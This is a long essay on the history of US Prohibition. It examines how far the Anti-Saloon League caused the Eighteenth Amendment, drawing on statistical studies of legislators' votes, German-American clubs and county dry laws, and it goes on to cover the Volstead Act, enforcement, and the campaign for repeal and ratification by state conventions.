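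But the Ohio result gave the wets an argument they could use for years. The humorist Will Rogers wrote that "Ohio was voted wet by the people and dry by their misrepresentatives." Kyvig argues that people remembered this one defeat and forgot the many state referendums the drys had won. The criticism was a little unfair, since every earlier amendment had also gone through state legislatures. Still, the close vote in the League's home state should have worried its leaders.

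Six days later the Court decided the *National Prohibition Cases*, which combined seven other challenges. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, represented a New Jersey brewer. He argued that the amendment was legislation and did not belong in a constitution. If it had only given Congress the power to ban liquor, he said, a majority could have changed the policy later, but because it imposed the ban itself, a minority of states could keep it in force forever. The drys had wanted an amendment for that same permanence. The Court rejected every argument against the amendment.

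### The Volstead Act

The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them or setting penalties. Congress did both in the National Prohibition Act of 1919, known as the Volstead Act after Andrew Volstead, the Minnesota Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee.

Accounts differ on who wrote the Volstead Act. Kyvig names Wheeler. Justin Steuart, Wheeler's former publicity secretary, reported that Wheeler often claimed to have combined his own rough draft with suggestions from a League committee. In this account, Congress made only minor changes to the combined draft. But Wheeler later claimed only to have gathered material for the Judiciary Committee, apparently to spare Volstead's feelings. Time credits Volstead, who became the committee's chairman by seniority and "was never a red-hot prohibitionist", although he had voted for Hobson's resolution in 1914.

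The League most likely supplied a draft, which the committee revised. Wheeler liked to take credit, but the League had been writing liquor bills for state legislatures for years, and few congressmen knew the subject as well as he did.

The act's most important provision defined an intoxicating drink as one with 0.5 percent alcohol or more, which included ordinary beer and light wine. Many people had expected the ban to cover only spirits, as some state laws did, and even the wartime law had allowed beer of up to 2.75 percent. The League and its allies insisted on the stricter limit.

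Jacob Ruppert, a New York brewer, sued for the right to make beer of 2.75 percent alcohol, but the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to set the limit at half a percent. The limit was harder to defend in public. Wheeler admitted in a letter that many congressmen could not honestly tell voters that a drink with half a percent of alcohol was intoxicating, and he wrote arguments for them to use in their districts.

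The act banned making, selling, transporting or possessing such drinks, with several exceptions:

- People could keep and drink liquor that they had acquired legally before the ban. The Yale Club in New York laid in enough to last fourteen years.
- Doctors could prescribe alcohol as medicine.
- Clergy could obtain wine for religious use.
- Households could preserve fruit by fermenting it, which in practice allowed homemade cider and wine.

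Any place where people illegally made, sold or kept liquor counted as a "nuisance". The owner could face fines, prison or the loss of property, and federal agents could enforce the law anywhere in the country.

President Wilson vetoed the bill on October 27, 1919. He had stayed neutral on the amendment, and his veto could not have stopped it from taking effect. He objected to the part of the bill that enforced the wartime ban. The fighting had ended almost a year earlier, and he disliked using the technical state of war to bring in Prohibition early.

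Wilson was too ill to fight for his veto of the Volstead Act, having collapsed a month earlier while campaigning for the Versailles peace treaty. The House overrode the veto the day he issued it. The Senate followed on October 28 by 65 to 20, the same count by which it had approved the amendment in August 1917. National Prohibition began on January 17, 1920.

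## How much of the victory was the League's doing?

The League's leaders believed that it had won the Eighteenth Amendment by moving a minority of voters from one candidate to another. Other explanations give the League a smaller part. Most voters may have wanted the saloons closed, and legislators may have obeyed them. The First World War may have silenced the German-American clubs and newspapers that defended beer. The major parties may have been too divided on liquor to resist any determined group. Rural Protestants may have been reacting to immigrants nearby, and would have voted dry no matter who organized them.

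More than one of these explanations can be true. Nine changed votes in the House would have defeated the amendment, so any cause that won the votes of at least nine members was decisive. Evidence that the war was decisive does not rule out that the League was too.

### Did legislators follow their voters?

Reliable opinion polls did not exist before the 1930s, but many states held referendums on liquor and published the results by county. The political scientists Olson and Snyder used these returns in *Dyadic Representation in the American North and South* (2021) to test whether legislators voted as their districts wished. Olson explains the method in *Prohibition, Parties, and Representation*, a post on the social science blog Broadstreet. The referendums covered statewide bans, tighter rules on particular drinks, and local option. For each district, Olson and Snyder averaged the dry share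 of the vote across all the referendums held there in a given period.

They compared that average with the share of alcohol-related roll calls in Congress on which a district's representatives had voted dry. For the states, they compared it with whether each district's member of the lower house had voted to ratify the Eighteenth Amendment.

Drier districts had drier legislators in both cases, and the relationship was about as strong in the South, where the Democrats faced little opposition, as in the North, where two parties competed. Olson and Snyder suggest that Southern primaries gave voters a real choice. In Wadesboro, North Carolina, in 1905, a local newspaper reported that the only two tickets in the primary were a "wet" one and a "dry" one. The wets won after the drys boycotted the vote. Liquor was also an easy issue to understand, and it did not divide the parties neatly.

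These results are the best evidence against the idea that a small minority frightened legislators into voting against their constituents. If the League had done that everywhere, legislators from wet districts would have voted dry almost as often as those from dry districts.

But the results leave room for the League's influence. They show that legislators from drier districts were more likely to vote dry, which doesn't mean that each legislator voted with the district's majority. Suppose that every member voted dry if at least 45 percent of the district had voted dry in referendums. The relationship would still look strong, but members from districts between 45 and 50 percent dry would be voting against the majority. A bloc of switching voters would have the most influence in these districts.

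Legislators seem to have been drier than their voters when they ratified the amendment. Olson reports much higher support overall in the ratification votes than in the congressional votes. The clearest case is Ohio, where voters rejected the amendment after their legislature had ratified it.

The referendum averages may also overstate support for a national ban, since they count votes for local option as dry votes. In the South, they reflect only the views of people who could still vote after the states had disenfranchised most Black men.

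The League may also have partly shaped the voters' opinions. It had been sending speakers and pamphlets to these counties for up to twenty years before some of the referendums. If the League persuaded voters, and legislators then followed those voters, it deserves credit for the result, but it won by persuasion rather than pressure politics.

### Which members changed their votes?

The House voted on nearly the same question in 1914 and 1917. Resch and Schneer (2022), in *Policy Consequences of Civil Society*, matched the two votes in 350 districts, leaving out those that states had created or substantially redrawn in between. They counted members who sat in both Congresses separately from those who took over a seat. "Not yes" means that a member voted no or did not vote.

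| Vote in 1914, then 1917 | Same member | New member | All districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yes, then yes | 31 | 49 | 80 |
| Yes, then not yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Yes both times | 102 | 46 | 148 |
| Not yes both times | 67 | 47 | 114 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 350 |

The drys made a net gain of 72 districts, 41 from new members and 31 from returning members, so the elections of 1914 and 1916 mattered more than changes of mind.

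Members who had not supported Hobson's resolution were also more likely to leave the House. New members replaced 96 of those 194, about half, compared with 54 of the 156 who had voted yes, about a third. This difference is consistent with the League's campaigns having worked, but most opponents of the resolution were Democrats, and the Republicans gained seats in both elections for reasons that had little to do with liquor. Some of the 96 had already lost their seats in November 1914, a month before the vote, so the League cannot have been punishing them for it.

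None of the 102 returning members who had voted for the amendment in 1914 abandoned it in 1917. Some must have sincerely supported Prohibition, but for the others, the recorded vote was a commitment that the League could hold them to.

The 31 returning members who switched to yes are harder to explain. They had faced re-election while the League was working hard, and then the country had gone to war. The House voted eight months after the declaration of war, so both the League's work and the war had time to influence them.

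### Did the war silence the opposition?

Resch and Schneer argue that the war mattered because it crippled the drys' best-organized opponents. In 1910 nearly 8 percent of Americans had been born in Germany or had two German-born parents. A 1914 directory lists more than 4,000 German-American social organizations in 44 states. Nearly a quarter were singing societies, and others were for gymnastics, shooting or the card game skat. Most met weekly, usually over beer.

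These clubs could act politically, and most belonged to the National German-American Alliance. The Alliance's methods resembled the League's. It testified at congressional hearings on liquor, urged immigrants to become citizens so they could vote, and distributed translated sample ballots so members could practice voting wet. German-language newspapers printed how local congressmen had voted. After the 1914 vote, an Omaha paper warned Nebraska's Republicans that they could achieve nothing without the state's foreign-born citizens.

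Resch and Schneer measured the strength of this network in each congressional district with an index that combined the number of clubs, German-language newspaper editions per week, and petitions German-American groups had sent to Congress. In 1914, members from districts with a stronger network were less likely to vote for Hobson's resolution, even after accounting for German and urban population, region, and the member's party and age. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a moderately large difference between districts, was associated with a 16-percentage-point lower chance of a yes vote.

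The relationship was strongest in the second-highest quarter of districts by German-American population, where the fall was about 25 points without those adjustments. Resch and Schneer suggest that members could ignore a tiny German community and would notice a very large one with little prompting from clubs. Bouton and colleagues found a similar pattern for gun owners, who influenced senators most in states where their numbers were moderate.

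From October 1917, wartime rules required German-language newspapers to give the post office translations of articles about the war or American politics, and many of the papers lost advertising. A newspaper directory lists 528 German-language papers and periodicals in 1915 and 276 in 1920. In House debates in 1914, members such as Julius Kahn of California praised German drinking habits as orderly and moderate, but almost nobody did so in December 1917.

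Resch and Schneer estimated the effect on the amendment by changing the prewar figures for clubs and newspapers in their model of the 1914 vote and leaving everything else the same. The model then predicted that 30 districts would switch from no to yes, or 11 counting only districts where it had also predicted both actual votes correctly. The amendment received 282 votes and needed 274. Without the 11 votes it would have had 271, and without the 30 it would have had 252, so Resch and Schneer conclude that it would have failed without the suppression.

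The conclusion is plausible but less secure than the numbers make it look, mainly because nobody knows how much of the clubs' decline came before the House voted. Resch and Schneer had club directories for 1914, 1916 and 1922, but not 1917. The average district had 9.7 clubs in 1914, 9.6 in 1916 and 4.8 in 1922, so the decline came after the country entered the war. To compare the two votes, Resch and Schneer assumed a steady decline between the dates they had. They think this understates the early losses because the pressure was heaviest in 1917 and 1918. But some of the most dramatic episodes came after the House vote. A mob in Collinsville, Illinois, lynched a German immigrant, Robert Präger, in April 1918, and the Senate held hearings on the Alliance's charter that year.

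The model also predicted the 1914 votes correctly in 77 percent of districts. That is respectable, but the difference between eight and eleven switched votes is small for a model that gets nearly one district in four wrong.

The districts that changed sides are another reason for caution. The table gives the number in each quarter, calculated from Resch and Schneer's percentages.

| Quarter of districts, by German-American population | Districts | Voted yes in 1914 | Switched to yes by 1917 |
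|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93 | 66 | 18 |
| Second-lowest | 84 | 40 | 27 |
| Second-highest | 79 | 32 | 17 |
| Highest | 94 | 18 | 18 |

Of the 80 switches, 45 came from districts with relatively few German-Americans, where the study found no clear effect from the decline of the clubs. Something else moved those members, whether the League, a change in public opinion or the war.

The effect was clear only in the second-highest quarter. Resch and Schneer estimate that halving the number of clubs there would raise the chance of a yes vote by about 10 percentage points. That would be about eight votes across 79 districts, but only if the number of clubs had already halved by December 1917. The highest quarter might add a few more, though the evidence there is weaker. So the suppression may well have supplied barely enough votes to make up the nine.

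Another possibility is that a congressman from a German-American district voted dry in 1917 to prove his own loyalty, even if every club in his district was still meeting. Resch and Schneer tried to separate local hostility from the decline of the clubs by using a count of anti-German incidents in 1917 and 1918. They found no link between the two, but most of the incidents happened after the vote.

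If the clubs did matter, the League benefited from their decline but did not cause most of it, because the hearings that Wheeler had secretly prompted came after the House vote.

### Did the parties stand aside?

Neither major party supported the Eighteenth Amendment or tried to stop it. *Constitutional Choices* searches the parties' platforms and presidents' major speeches from 1872 to 1940 for words such as "temperance", "prohibition" and "sumptuary" (an old term for laws against personal indulgence). Presidents said almost nothing about liquor in their inaugural addresses and annual messages to Congress before 1920. The Republicans had supported temperance legislation in their platforms in the late 1880s and early 1890s, when the Prohibition Party was strongest, but had dropped the subject by 1900. When the Democrats mentioned temperance laws, they opposed them.

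The Eighteenth is the only amendment since the founding period to pass without the support of either major party. One or both parties had repeatedly backed the other amendments of its era, on the income tax, the direct election of senators and votes for women, before Congress proposed them.

Both parties had wets and drys, so neither could take a side without losing some of its voters. The House elected in 1916 had 216 Republicans, 210 Democrats and nine members of smaller parties, who held the balance of power. With control so uncertain, party leaders had good reason to avoid a fight over prohibition. An amendment suited them because it let Congress pass the question to the states.

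The Eighteenth Amendment would have failed if either party's leaders had persuaded one in fifteen of their dry members to vote no.

The national parties' silence on Prohibition was a condition of the League's success but did not cause it. The parties were just as silent in 1914, when Hobson's resolution failed, so their silence cannot explain what changed over the next three years. State parties and candidates often took sides.

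The League had helped to keep the national parties silent on prohibition. Unlike the Prohibition Party, it asked nothing of them, so a party leader could let his dry members deal with the League while his wet members dealt with the brewers. This worked only while both parties had wet and dry wings, so the League had good reason to keep prohibition from becoming one party's issue.

### Did fear of immigrants make counties go dry?

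In *Group Threat and Policy Change*, the sociologists Andrews and Seguin (2015) looked for the causes of dry laws in the makeup of local populations. They recorded the year each county and state first went dry between 1890 and 1919, when 1,717 counties adopted a dry law at least once. They then estimated each wet county's chance of going dry in the next year from the makeup of its own population and that of its neighbors.

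Immigrants from Germany, Ireland and Italy made the largest difference to whether a county went dry. Each additional percentage point in their share of a county's population lowered the yearly chance of a dry law by 18 to 23 percent. A county where they made up 9 percent of the population, a higher share than in nine out of ten counties, was about 70 percent less likely to go dry in a given year than the average county, where they made up about 3.5 percent. In Michigan in 1910, no county with an above-average share of these immigrants had a dry law.

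Immigrants in neighboring counties had the opposite effect. Andrews and Seguin scored each county by multiplying its native-born share by the immigrant share in neighboring counties. A county with a high score, mostly native-born but bordering large immigrant communities, was about twice as likely to go dry in a given year as one with an average score. Nearby cities had a similar but smaller effect. Andrews and Seguin think native-born residents felt threatened by immigrants they saw often, and used liquor laws to defend their own standing.

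Part of the pattern could have other explanations. Residents of a dry county beside a wet one had practical reasons to complain about drunks and smuggled beer, whatever they thought of Germans. Andrews and Seguin allowed for neighboring counties that had already gone dry, but not for the number of saloons across the county line.

Churches supplied the League's voters, but church membership had a weaker effect. Each extra percentage point of evangelical Protestants raised the yearly chance of a dry law by about 1 percent, while each extra point of Catholics, Lutherans and members of similar churches lowered it by 2 to 3 percent. Andrews and Seguin conclude that the strength of the opposition explained more than the strength of the drys' supporters. This fits Resch and Schneer's account of Congress, where the drys also gained most when and where their opponents were weak.

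States with many German, Irish and Italian immigrants were less likely to go dry, but immigrants in neighboring states made no clear difference, unlike those in neighboring counties. Andrews and Seguin think this is because threat depends on contact, which is rarer between states than between counties. With only 44 states to compare, however, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Did the League's strategy work?

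The League expected local victories to lead to state prohibition, and national prohibition to follow once enough states had gone dry. Its Michigan branch told voters in a leaflet that no state had recently gone dry until local option had dried half its territory. Two statistical studies, however, give little support to the idea that local prohibition led to state prohibition.

In Andrews and Seguin's analysis, states with more dry counties were no more likely to adopt a statewide ban. The economists Poelmans, Dove and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Factors influencing the timing and type of state-level alcohol prohibitions*, which uses seventy years of data to compare the factors that led states to choose local option, a prohibition statute or a constitutional ban. In *Adjusting the Lights*, Poelmans and Taylor (2022) summarize the result as showing that local option substituted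 for statewide prohibition rather than leading to it.

The reason may be that wets often accepted local option as a compromise, because it kept liquor legal in the rest of the state. Brewing states such as Pennsylvania, Ohio, Wisconsin and New York all passed local option laws. By 1906 more than half of the country's counties were dry, but only three states were.

The statistics do not show that dry counties led to statewide bans, which is a problem for Szymanski's argument that local demands helped the League succeed.

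Local option may still have helped the League in Congress. An amendment needed dry congressmen and state legislators, not statewide bans, and dry counties could help elect both. A state such as Illinois, which had many dry counties but no statewide ban, could send several dry members to Washington. The statistical studies do not go below the state level, so they do not test this possibility.

Andrews and Seguin do not measure organizations in their article either, and they name the League and the WCTU as the most important omissions. Their wider project collected data on both groups in each state. According to the project's report, posted on Grantome, preliminary results show that the League was "extraordinarily successful" in passing prohibition laws, while the WCTU was not.

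That contrast is the most direct statistical support for the League's importance, but it is weak. The report gives no figures or explanation of how the researchers measured success. The League may also have been strongest where dry laws were likely to pass anyway. The same problem applies to the WCTU, which organized first in states where Republicans controlled the whole legislature, according to research by Chamberlain and Yanus that Woodward-Burns cites.

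The WCTU also worked under harder conditions than the League. Few of its members had a vote they could use to threaten a legislator, and it was most active in the 1880s and early 1890s, when state bans were harder to win than in the League's best years. The project's report credits the WCTU in particular with bringing out dry voters in local elections, so some victories that look like the League's may have depended on the WCTU's work.

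### Was Prohibition minority rule?

Woodward-Burns concludes that the drys pushed for a national ban "contrary to voters' preferences", while Olson and Snyder found that legislators followed their districts. Both can be right, because a country can have dry majorities in most of its districts and a wet majority overall.

Suppose that 290 of the 435 House districts are 55 percent dry, and the other 145, mostly in big cities, are 30 percent dry. If all districts have the same number of voters, 46.7 percent of voters are dry. Yet if every member votes as his district wishes, the amendment gets exactly two-thirds of the votes in the House. Ratification would give the drys a further advantage, because each state counts equally.

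Nobody knows whether the real country looked like this in 1917, because it never held a national vote on Prohibition and voters in the referendums decided only for their own state.

The answer also depends on which victory is meant. Most voters in most counties probably wanted the saloons closed, and by 1917 a majority in perhaps half the states wanted some kind of statewide ban. There is no good evidence that a national majority ever wanted to outlaw beer in every state. If a majority strong enough to pass an amendment did exist, it must have shrunk very quickly, since the country repealed the amendment within fourteen years. Schrad (2007) complains that most histories explain either the adoption or the repeal of Prohibition and neglect the other, which leads to unsatisfactory explanations of both.

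Many people would vote dry in a referendum, but far fewer would abandon their party over liquor, and the League's voters were a minority in this narrower sense. That smaller group gave politicians a reason to act on a preference that the larger group held only mildly. In a dry district, the League was enforcing the majority's view, but in a closely divided one it could get a dry vote from a member whose constituents did not want one. Olson and Snyder's results suggest that enforcing the majority's view was more common, but with only eight votes to spare, the closely divided districts could still have decided the outcome.

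### What can the League take credit for?

The League's claim to credit is strongest for the form the law took. It chose Hobson's plan over Morrison's milder one and insisted on the strict alcohol limit in the Volstead Act. A different group of drys might have settled for closing saloons or banning spirits. Neither the voters nor the war required a ban on weak beer.

The League also had much to do with the timing, since it chose when to start the campaign and when to bring the amendment back to the House. But the war, which was not the League's doing, weakened the opposition at the right moment.

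Without the war's effect on the vote, the amendment might have failed in December 1917. A defeat by a few votes would not have ended the campaign, since the League could have tried again in the House elected in 1918, before the cities gained their extra seats. But most state legislatures would have missed the chance to ratify in January 1919 and would not have met again in regular session until 1921. By then many people would have lived under the wartime ban for more than a year, and the wets would have had time to organize.

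Churches, local conflicts and older organizations contributed a good deal to the spread of dry counties and states. Several states had adopted bans in the 1850s and 1880s, before the League existed, and rural, native-born Protestant counties would probably have kept voting dry in the 1910s without it.

A national ban was different, because other groups had the same voters to draw on and none had come close to winning one. The Prohibition Party had called for an amendment since 1876, and the WCTU had campaigned for prohibition for nearly as long, but neither had brought an amendment to a vote in the House. The major parties did not want the issue, and scattered local majorities could not coordinate on their own. The League won a two-thirds vote in the House for an amendment about four years after adopting that goal.

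Without the League, the country would most likely have had twenty-five or thirty dry states, federal laws to keep liquor out of them, and legal breweries in places such as New York and Wisconsin.

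## Why was Prohibition repealed?

After the Eighteenth Amendment took effect, the League's leaders disagreed about how to defend it. Ernest Cherrington, who ran its publications, thought the law would last only if Americans lost the wish to drink, so he wanted to put the League's money into education. Wayne Wheeler wanted to spend it on strict enforcement and on keeping Congress dry. When the League's superintendent, Purley Baker, died in 1924, Wheeler's side won the contest to succeed him, and F. Scott McBride got the post instead of Cherrington.

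Wheeler had good reason to favor enforcement over education, since education would take a generation and a hostile Congress could cripple the law much sooner. But enforcement gave people who had only wanted the saloons closed no new reason to support a total ban.

Money was short for either plan, because many subscribers thought the battle was over. The League's reputation also suffered. In 1924 a New York jury convicted William Anderson, the head of the state's league, of forgery for falsifying its accounts, and he went to prison. Elsewhere, local League workers cooperated with the Ku Klux Klan, whose members were also hunting bootleggers. The historian Jack Blocker, in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 article, blames the League's dominant wing for this alignment, because it would not tolerate any breach of the law. Many young people came to see Prohibition as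 part of a stifling older order.

Wheeler died in September 1927. James Cannon, a Southern Methodist bishop, replaced him as the leading dry spokesman, but nobody in the League had Wheeler's knowledge of Congress.

### Enforcement and jobs

The Volstead Act created a new federal police force. Most federal employees had to pass a civil service examination, but Wheeler had fought to exempt prohibition agents. Members of Congress could therefore recommend their own supporters, and the League had a say in who was suitable. This gave Wheeler jobs to hand out, which he had lacked when he competed with city bosses.

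Prohibition agents were often incompetent or corrupt. In 1926 Colvin, a writer who supported Prohibition, complained that they owed their jobs to local politicians and responded to local pressure, which he called "the worst form of local option" (García-Jimeno, 2011, *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*). In 1927 Congress created a Bureau of Prohibition and put its employees under the civil service.

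Ley and Clayton argue in *Constitutional Choices* that losing this patronage cost the League support in Congress. That fits the League's habit of winning votes from politicians it had not persuaded. But the loss of support took several years to appear. According to Kyvig, the Congress elected in 1928 had more drys than any before it, and the House did not hold its first roll call on repeal until March 1932. Wheeler also died in the same year as the reform, so it is hard to tell whether his death or the loss of patronage mattered more.

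Enforcement had problems that better agents could not have solved. The League expected state and local police to do most of the work. It did not press Congress for a large federal force, partly to avoid a quarrel with Southern officials protective of states' rights. But a state could stop helping, and New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923. Federal prosecutions under Prohibition rose from just over 100 per million people in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up 80 percent of all federal criminal cases. Courts coped by holding "bargain days", when offenders pleaded guilty and paid a small fine.

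### What did the law do to drinking?

Prohibition destroyed the legal alcohol industry. Blocker reports in Skeptic that the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of legal liquor retailers fell by 90 percent.

Prohibition's effect on drinking is hard to measure because nobody taxed or counted illegal liquor. Blocker relies on indirect signs, such as deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism and arrests for drunkenness. These fell steeply in the late 1910s and the first years of Prohibition, then rose, but generally stayed below their peaks of 1900 to 1915. When tax records resumed after repeal, Americans of drinking age were consuming about 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol a year, less than half the pre-Prohibition peak of 2.6 gallons. Some of that drop must be due to the poverty of the Depression, but consumption did not pass the old peak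 until the early 1970s.

*Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills, 2004) gives a smaller estimate. Using death rates by state, it finds that constitutional Prohibition cut cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 percent, while the earlier state bans had little effect. Part of the decline began before 1920 and probably had other causes.

Prohibition reduced drinking by an uncertain amount, but many people believed that drinking had increased. John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had given the League about $350,000, announced in June 1932 that he now favored repeal. He wrote that drinking had increased, that the speakeasy (an illegal bar) had replaced the saloon, and that respect for all law had fallen. He was probably wrong about the amount of drinking, but some of it had become more visible. Women who had once drunk at home now drank in speakeasies, and college students drank more openly.

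The Volstead Act's strict alcohol limit also applied to many of the people who had voted dry. They had wanted to control other people's drinking and thought their own was harmless.

### How cities learned the costs

García-Jimeno explains the turn against Prohibition as the result of learning. In the model, each person has a moral view of drinking, which hardly changes, and a belief about how a ban will affect crime, which can change quickly. The people of a city jointly decide how strictly to enforce the ban, and their choice affects the number of murders. They then observe the homicide rate, revise their beliefs, and choose again.

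Strict enforcement can raise the murder rate for several reasons. Illegal dealers cannot take disputes to court, so some settle them by force. Raids tend to drive out the less violent dealers first and use police time that could go to other crimes.

García-Jimeno fitted the model to records of homicides, drunkenness arrests and police spending in American cities between 1911 and 1936, along with votes on liquor. Prohibition raised the homicide rate by an estimated 15 to 20 percent on average, and by more where enforcement was stricter. The alcohol supply was down about 35 percent at its lowest point, around three years after the ban began, and then recovered quickly. This account is more pessimistic than Blocker's, partly because it depends on a model of city life, while Blocker gives weight to consumption after repeal.

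At the start, almost everyone expected Prohibition to go well. Wets and drys disagreed far more about whether drinking was wrong than about what a ban would do to crime. The model predicts that if people had been less optimistic, cities would have enforced the law less strictly, crime would have risen less, and opinion would have changed more slowly. Wheeler's insistence on enforcement may therefore have helped turn voters against the law.

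After Prohibition began, the wet share of the vote in liquor referendums was about 30 percentage points higher than before in the Northeast, 20 points higher in the Midwest and West, and 10 points higher in the South. Many of the later votes took place during the Depression, so these figures cannot show how much of the change came from crime. Blocker objects to the crime explanation because voters heard plenty about lawlessness in the 1920s and still elected Herbert Hoover, a defender of Prohibition, in 1928.

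In the spring of 1929, months before the stock market crash, Wisconsin voters favored repealing the state's Prohibition enforcement law by 350,337 to 196,402, or 64 percent. Four years later, about 80 percent voted to end national Prohibition. At least in this wet state, most voters had turned against enforcement before the Depression, which probably added to the majority.

### The repeal organizations

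The main wet organization for most of the 1920s was the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA), led by William Stayton. Its backers were mostly wealthy businessmen, including the brothers Pierre and Irénée du Pont and John Raskob, a Catholic financier who worked with them. They objected above all to federal power over what they saw as a local matter. This argument persuaded few voters. In 1928 the AAPA intervened in 56 races for Congress, and wets won only 19.

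The AAPA reorganized that year and set up a research department with an initial budget of $100,000 a year. It produced thirteen pamphlets on subjects such as crime, corruption and foreign liquor laws, and distributed more than 1.1 million copies. Newspapers printed summaries, which reached many more people. The pamphlets were campaign material, but they gave the wets a fuller case than warnings about the Constitution had.

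Pauline Sabin gave up her seat on the Republican National Committee to work for repeal and led the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, founded in 1929. Hundreds of thousands of women joined. Because of the WCTU, politicians had long assumed that women were dry, and Sabin's members made that hard to believe.

Joseph Choate's Voluntary Committee of Lawyers supplied legal arguments. Choate said repeal mattered more than which party governed. In June 1932 these groups joined the Crusaders, another anti-Prohibition organization, and a hotel trade association in a United Repeal Council under Pierre du Pont.

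### What did the wets copy from the League?

Repealers imitated the League most clearly in Pennsylvania in 1930, according to Kyvig. Gifford Pinchot, a committed dry, was running for the Republican nomination for governor against Francis Brown, who belonged to a party machine whose candidates were privately wet but publicly vague. The AAPA's state branch entered its own candidate, Thomas Phillips, who won 281,000 votes. He apparently took most of them from Brown, and Pinchot won by about 15,000. The AAPA thought it had shown that it held the balance of power, as the League once had.

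The AAPA had acted more like the Prohibition Party did in 1884, because its separate candidate helped the more hostile man win. The League would have offered Brown its support in exchange for a promise. The AAPA moved closer to League practice in the general election, when several of its Republican directors endorsed a wet Democrat, and it rejected a proposal to become a permanent third party. Even so, Republican politicians had learned that a vague position could lose them wet votes.

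The wets were better at getting votes on record. In March 1932 they forced a House vote on whether to take a proposal for state control of liquor out of committee. They lost 227 to 187, but they now had a record of nearly every member's position before the November election. The drys had gained a similar record from the Hobson resolution in 1914.

The wets also borrowed the League's best argument for persuading hesitant politicians. The League had once asked Congress only to let the states decide, and the wets reminded Congress of this when they asked only that the people have a vote.

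They did not copy the League's neutrality between the parties. The AAPA was officially nonpartisan, but Al Smith, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1928, was wet, and he chose Raskob as the party's national chairman. Smith lost heavily to Hoover, and Raskob spent the next four years trying to commit the Democrats to repeal. He also gave the party a permanent staff, paid for partly with his own money, and appointed Jouett Shouse to it. Shouse, a former Kansas congressman, had voted for the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917, when the WCTU was strong in his district, but by 1932 he was one of the leading wets.

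Tying repeal to the Democratic Party was risky, and until 1930 it looked like a mistake. But it meant that any large Democratic victory would count as a vote for repeal, whatever had caused it. The League had always avoided tying Prohibition to one party, but Hoover's public defense of the law made it a Republican cause shortly before his party lost badly.

### The Depression and the 1932 platforms

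The Depression gave voters more urgent concerns than drink and gave the wets a new argument, that a legal liquor trade would employ people and pay taxes. Boudreaux and Pritchard think the taxes mattered most. Their figures, converted here to millions of dollars at 1930 prices, show how fast federal income fell.

| Year | Income tax receipts | All federal receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 2,272 | 3,766 |
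| 1930 | 2,411 | 4,058 |
| 1931 | 2,040 | 3,416 |
| 1932 | 1,292 | 2,352 |
| 1933 | 962 | 2,573 |

The income tax had made it possible to give up liquor taxes in 1917. Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that Congress needed liquor taxes again when income tax receipts collapsed. They cite a House leader of the repeal campaign, who said in 1934 that repeal would have taken at least ten more years without the revenue argument. Liquor taxes rose from 2 percent of federal revenue in 1933 to 13 percent in 1936.

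Some rich wets had hoped that repeal would lower their income taxes, and Pierre du Pont claimed that liquor taxes on the British model could replace the income tax entirely. After repeal, income tax rates fell for most people who paid it, but not for the richest.

Public opinion had already moved a long way by 1930. In a poll that year by the magazine Literary Digest, only 30.5 percent of respondents wanted to keep the law as it was, while the rest chose either repealing the amendment or modifying the Volstead Act. In 1932 the magazine asked only whether to keep or repeal Prohibition, and 73.5 percent of nearly 4.7 million respondents chose repeal. The share who wanted to keep Prohibition had fallen only about four points, to 26.5 percent. The magazine did not poll representative samples, and its 1936 poll predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election, but the 1932 result was very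 close to the vote in the states a year later. It seems that by the worst years of the Depression most people had already given up on the existing law, and those who had hoped only to soften it now accepted repeal.

Both parties met in Chicago in June 1932. Hoover's supporters wrote a Republican plank that proposed a new amendment. It would let states allow liquor, but the federal government would keep the power to protect dry states and prevent the return of the saloon. Delegates who wanted outright repeal lost by 690 votes to 460.

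The Democratic front-runner, Franklin Roosevelt, wanted a vague plank too, because he needed Southern delegates. But the convention opposed Prohibition more strongly than he did, and his managers let his delegates vote as they liked. The Democrats endorsed repeal by about 934 votes to 213 and called for legal beer in the meantime. Roosevelt then told them, "Your candidate wants repeal." He won the presidency easily in November.

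### Getting around thirteen states

Thirteen states could block repeal, as they could have blocked the Eighteenth Amendment. If state legislatures voted on ratification, the drys needed to hold only one chamber in each of those states. Rural districts were overrepresented in most legislatures, and some members had voted dry for their whole careers.

Article V also allowed ratification by state conventions, a method no state had used for an amendment since the Constitution was adopted. Selden Bacon, a New York lawyer, revived the idea in 1930, arguing that the Eighteenth Amendment was void because it took away individual rights, which only conventions elected by the people could surrender. The AAPA printed 25,000 copies of his report. Bacon's group then defended William Sprague, a New Jersey bootlegger caught moving beer, and in December 1930 a federal judge, William Clark, agreed that ratification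 by legislatures had been invalid.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Clark's ruling two months later, holding that Article V let Congress choose the method of ratification. But the ruling drew attention to conventions, as Clark had hoped it would even if it was reversed. In January 1931 Hoover's commission on law enforcement, chaired by George Wickersham, reported that the way the states had ratified Prohibition had caused resentment. Three of its members, including Wickersham, recommended putting repeal to elected conventions. Both party platforms endorsed conventions in 1932.

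The plan to ratify repeal through state conventions nearly failed in the Senate. The Judiciary Committee sent the floor an amendment to be ratified by state legislatures instead, because special elections would be expensive and states were short of money. Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana predicted that conventions would delay ratification by at least two years. *Liquor Laws and Constitutional Conventions* (Davis, 2008) describes how the Senate restored the conventions after the AAPA threatened to withdraw its support.

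Legislatures still had to pass laws to set up the elections, and senators could not agree on what would happen if a legislature refused. But a dry legislator now had to decide only whether to let people vote. Refusing would have been awkward, just as opposing a local option bill had been a generation earlier.

Most states also chose their delegates in a way that removed the rural advantage. Voters usually picked between a wet and a dry list, and twenty-five states elected delegates from the state as a whole, so a wet majority of any size could win every seat there. In practice the elections worked as state referendums, and the conventions were formalities. Alabama made its delegates swear to follow the result, and the record of New Mexico's convention fills about a page and a half. Maine's highest court thought that a convention had to be free to deliberate, but Alabama's disagreed.

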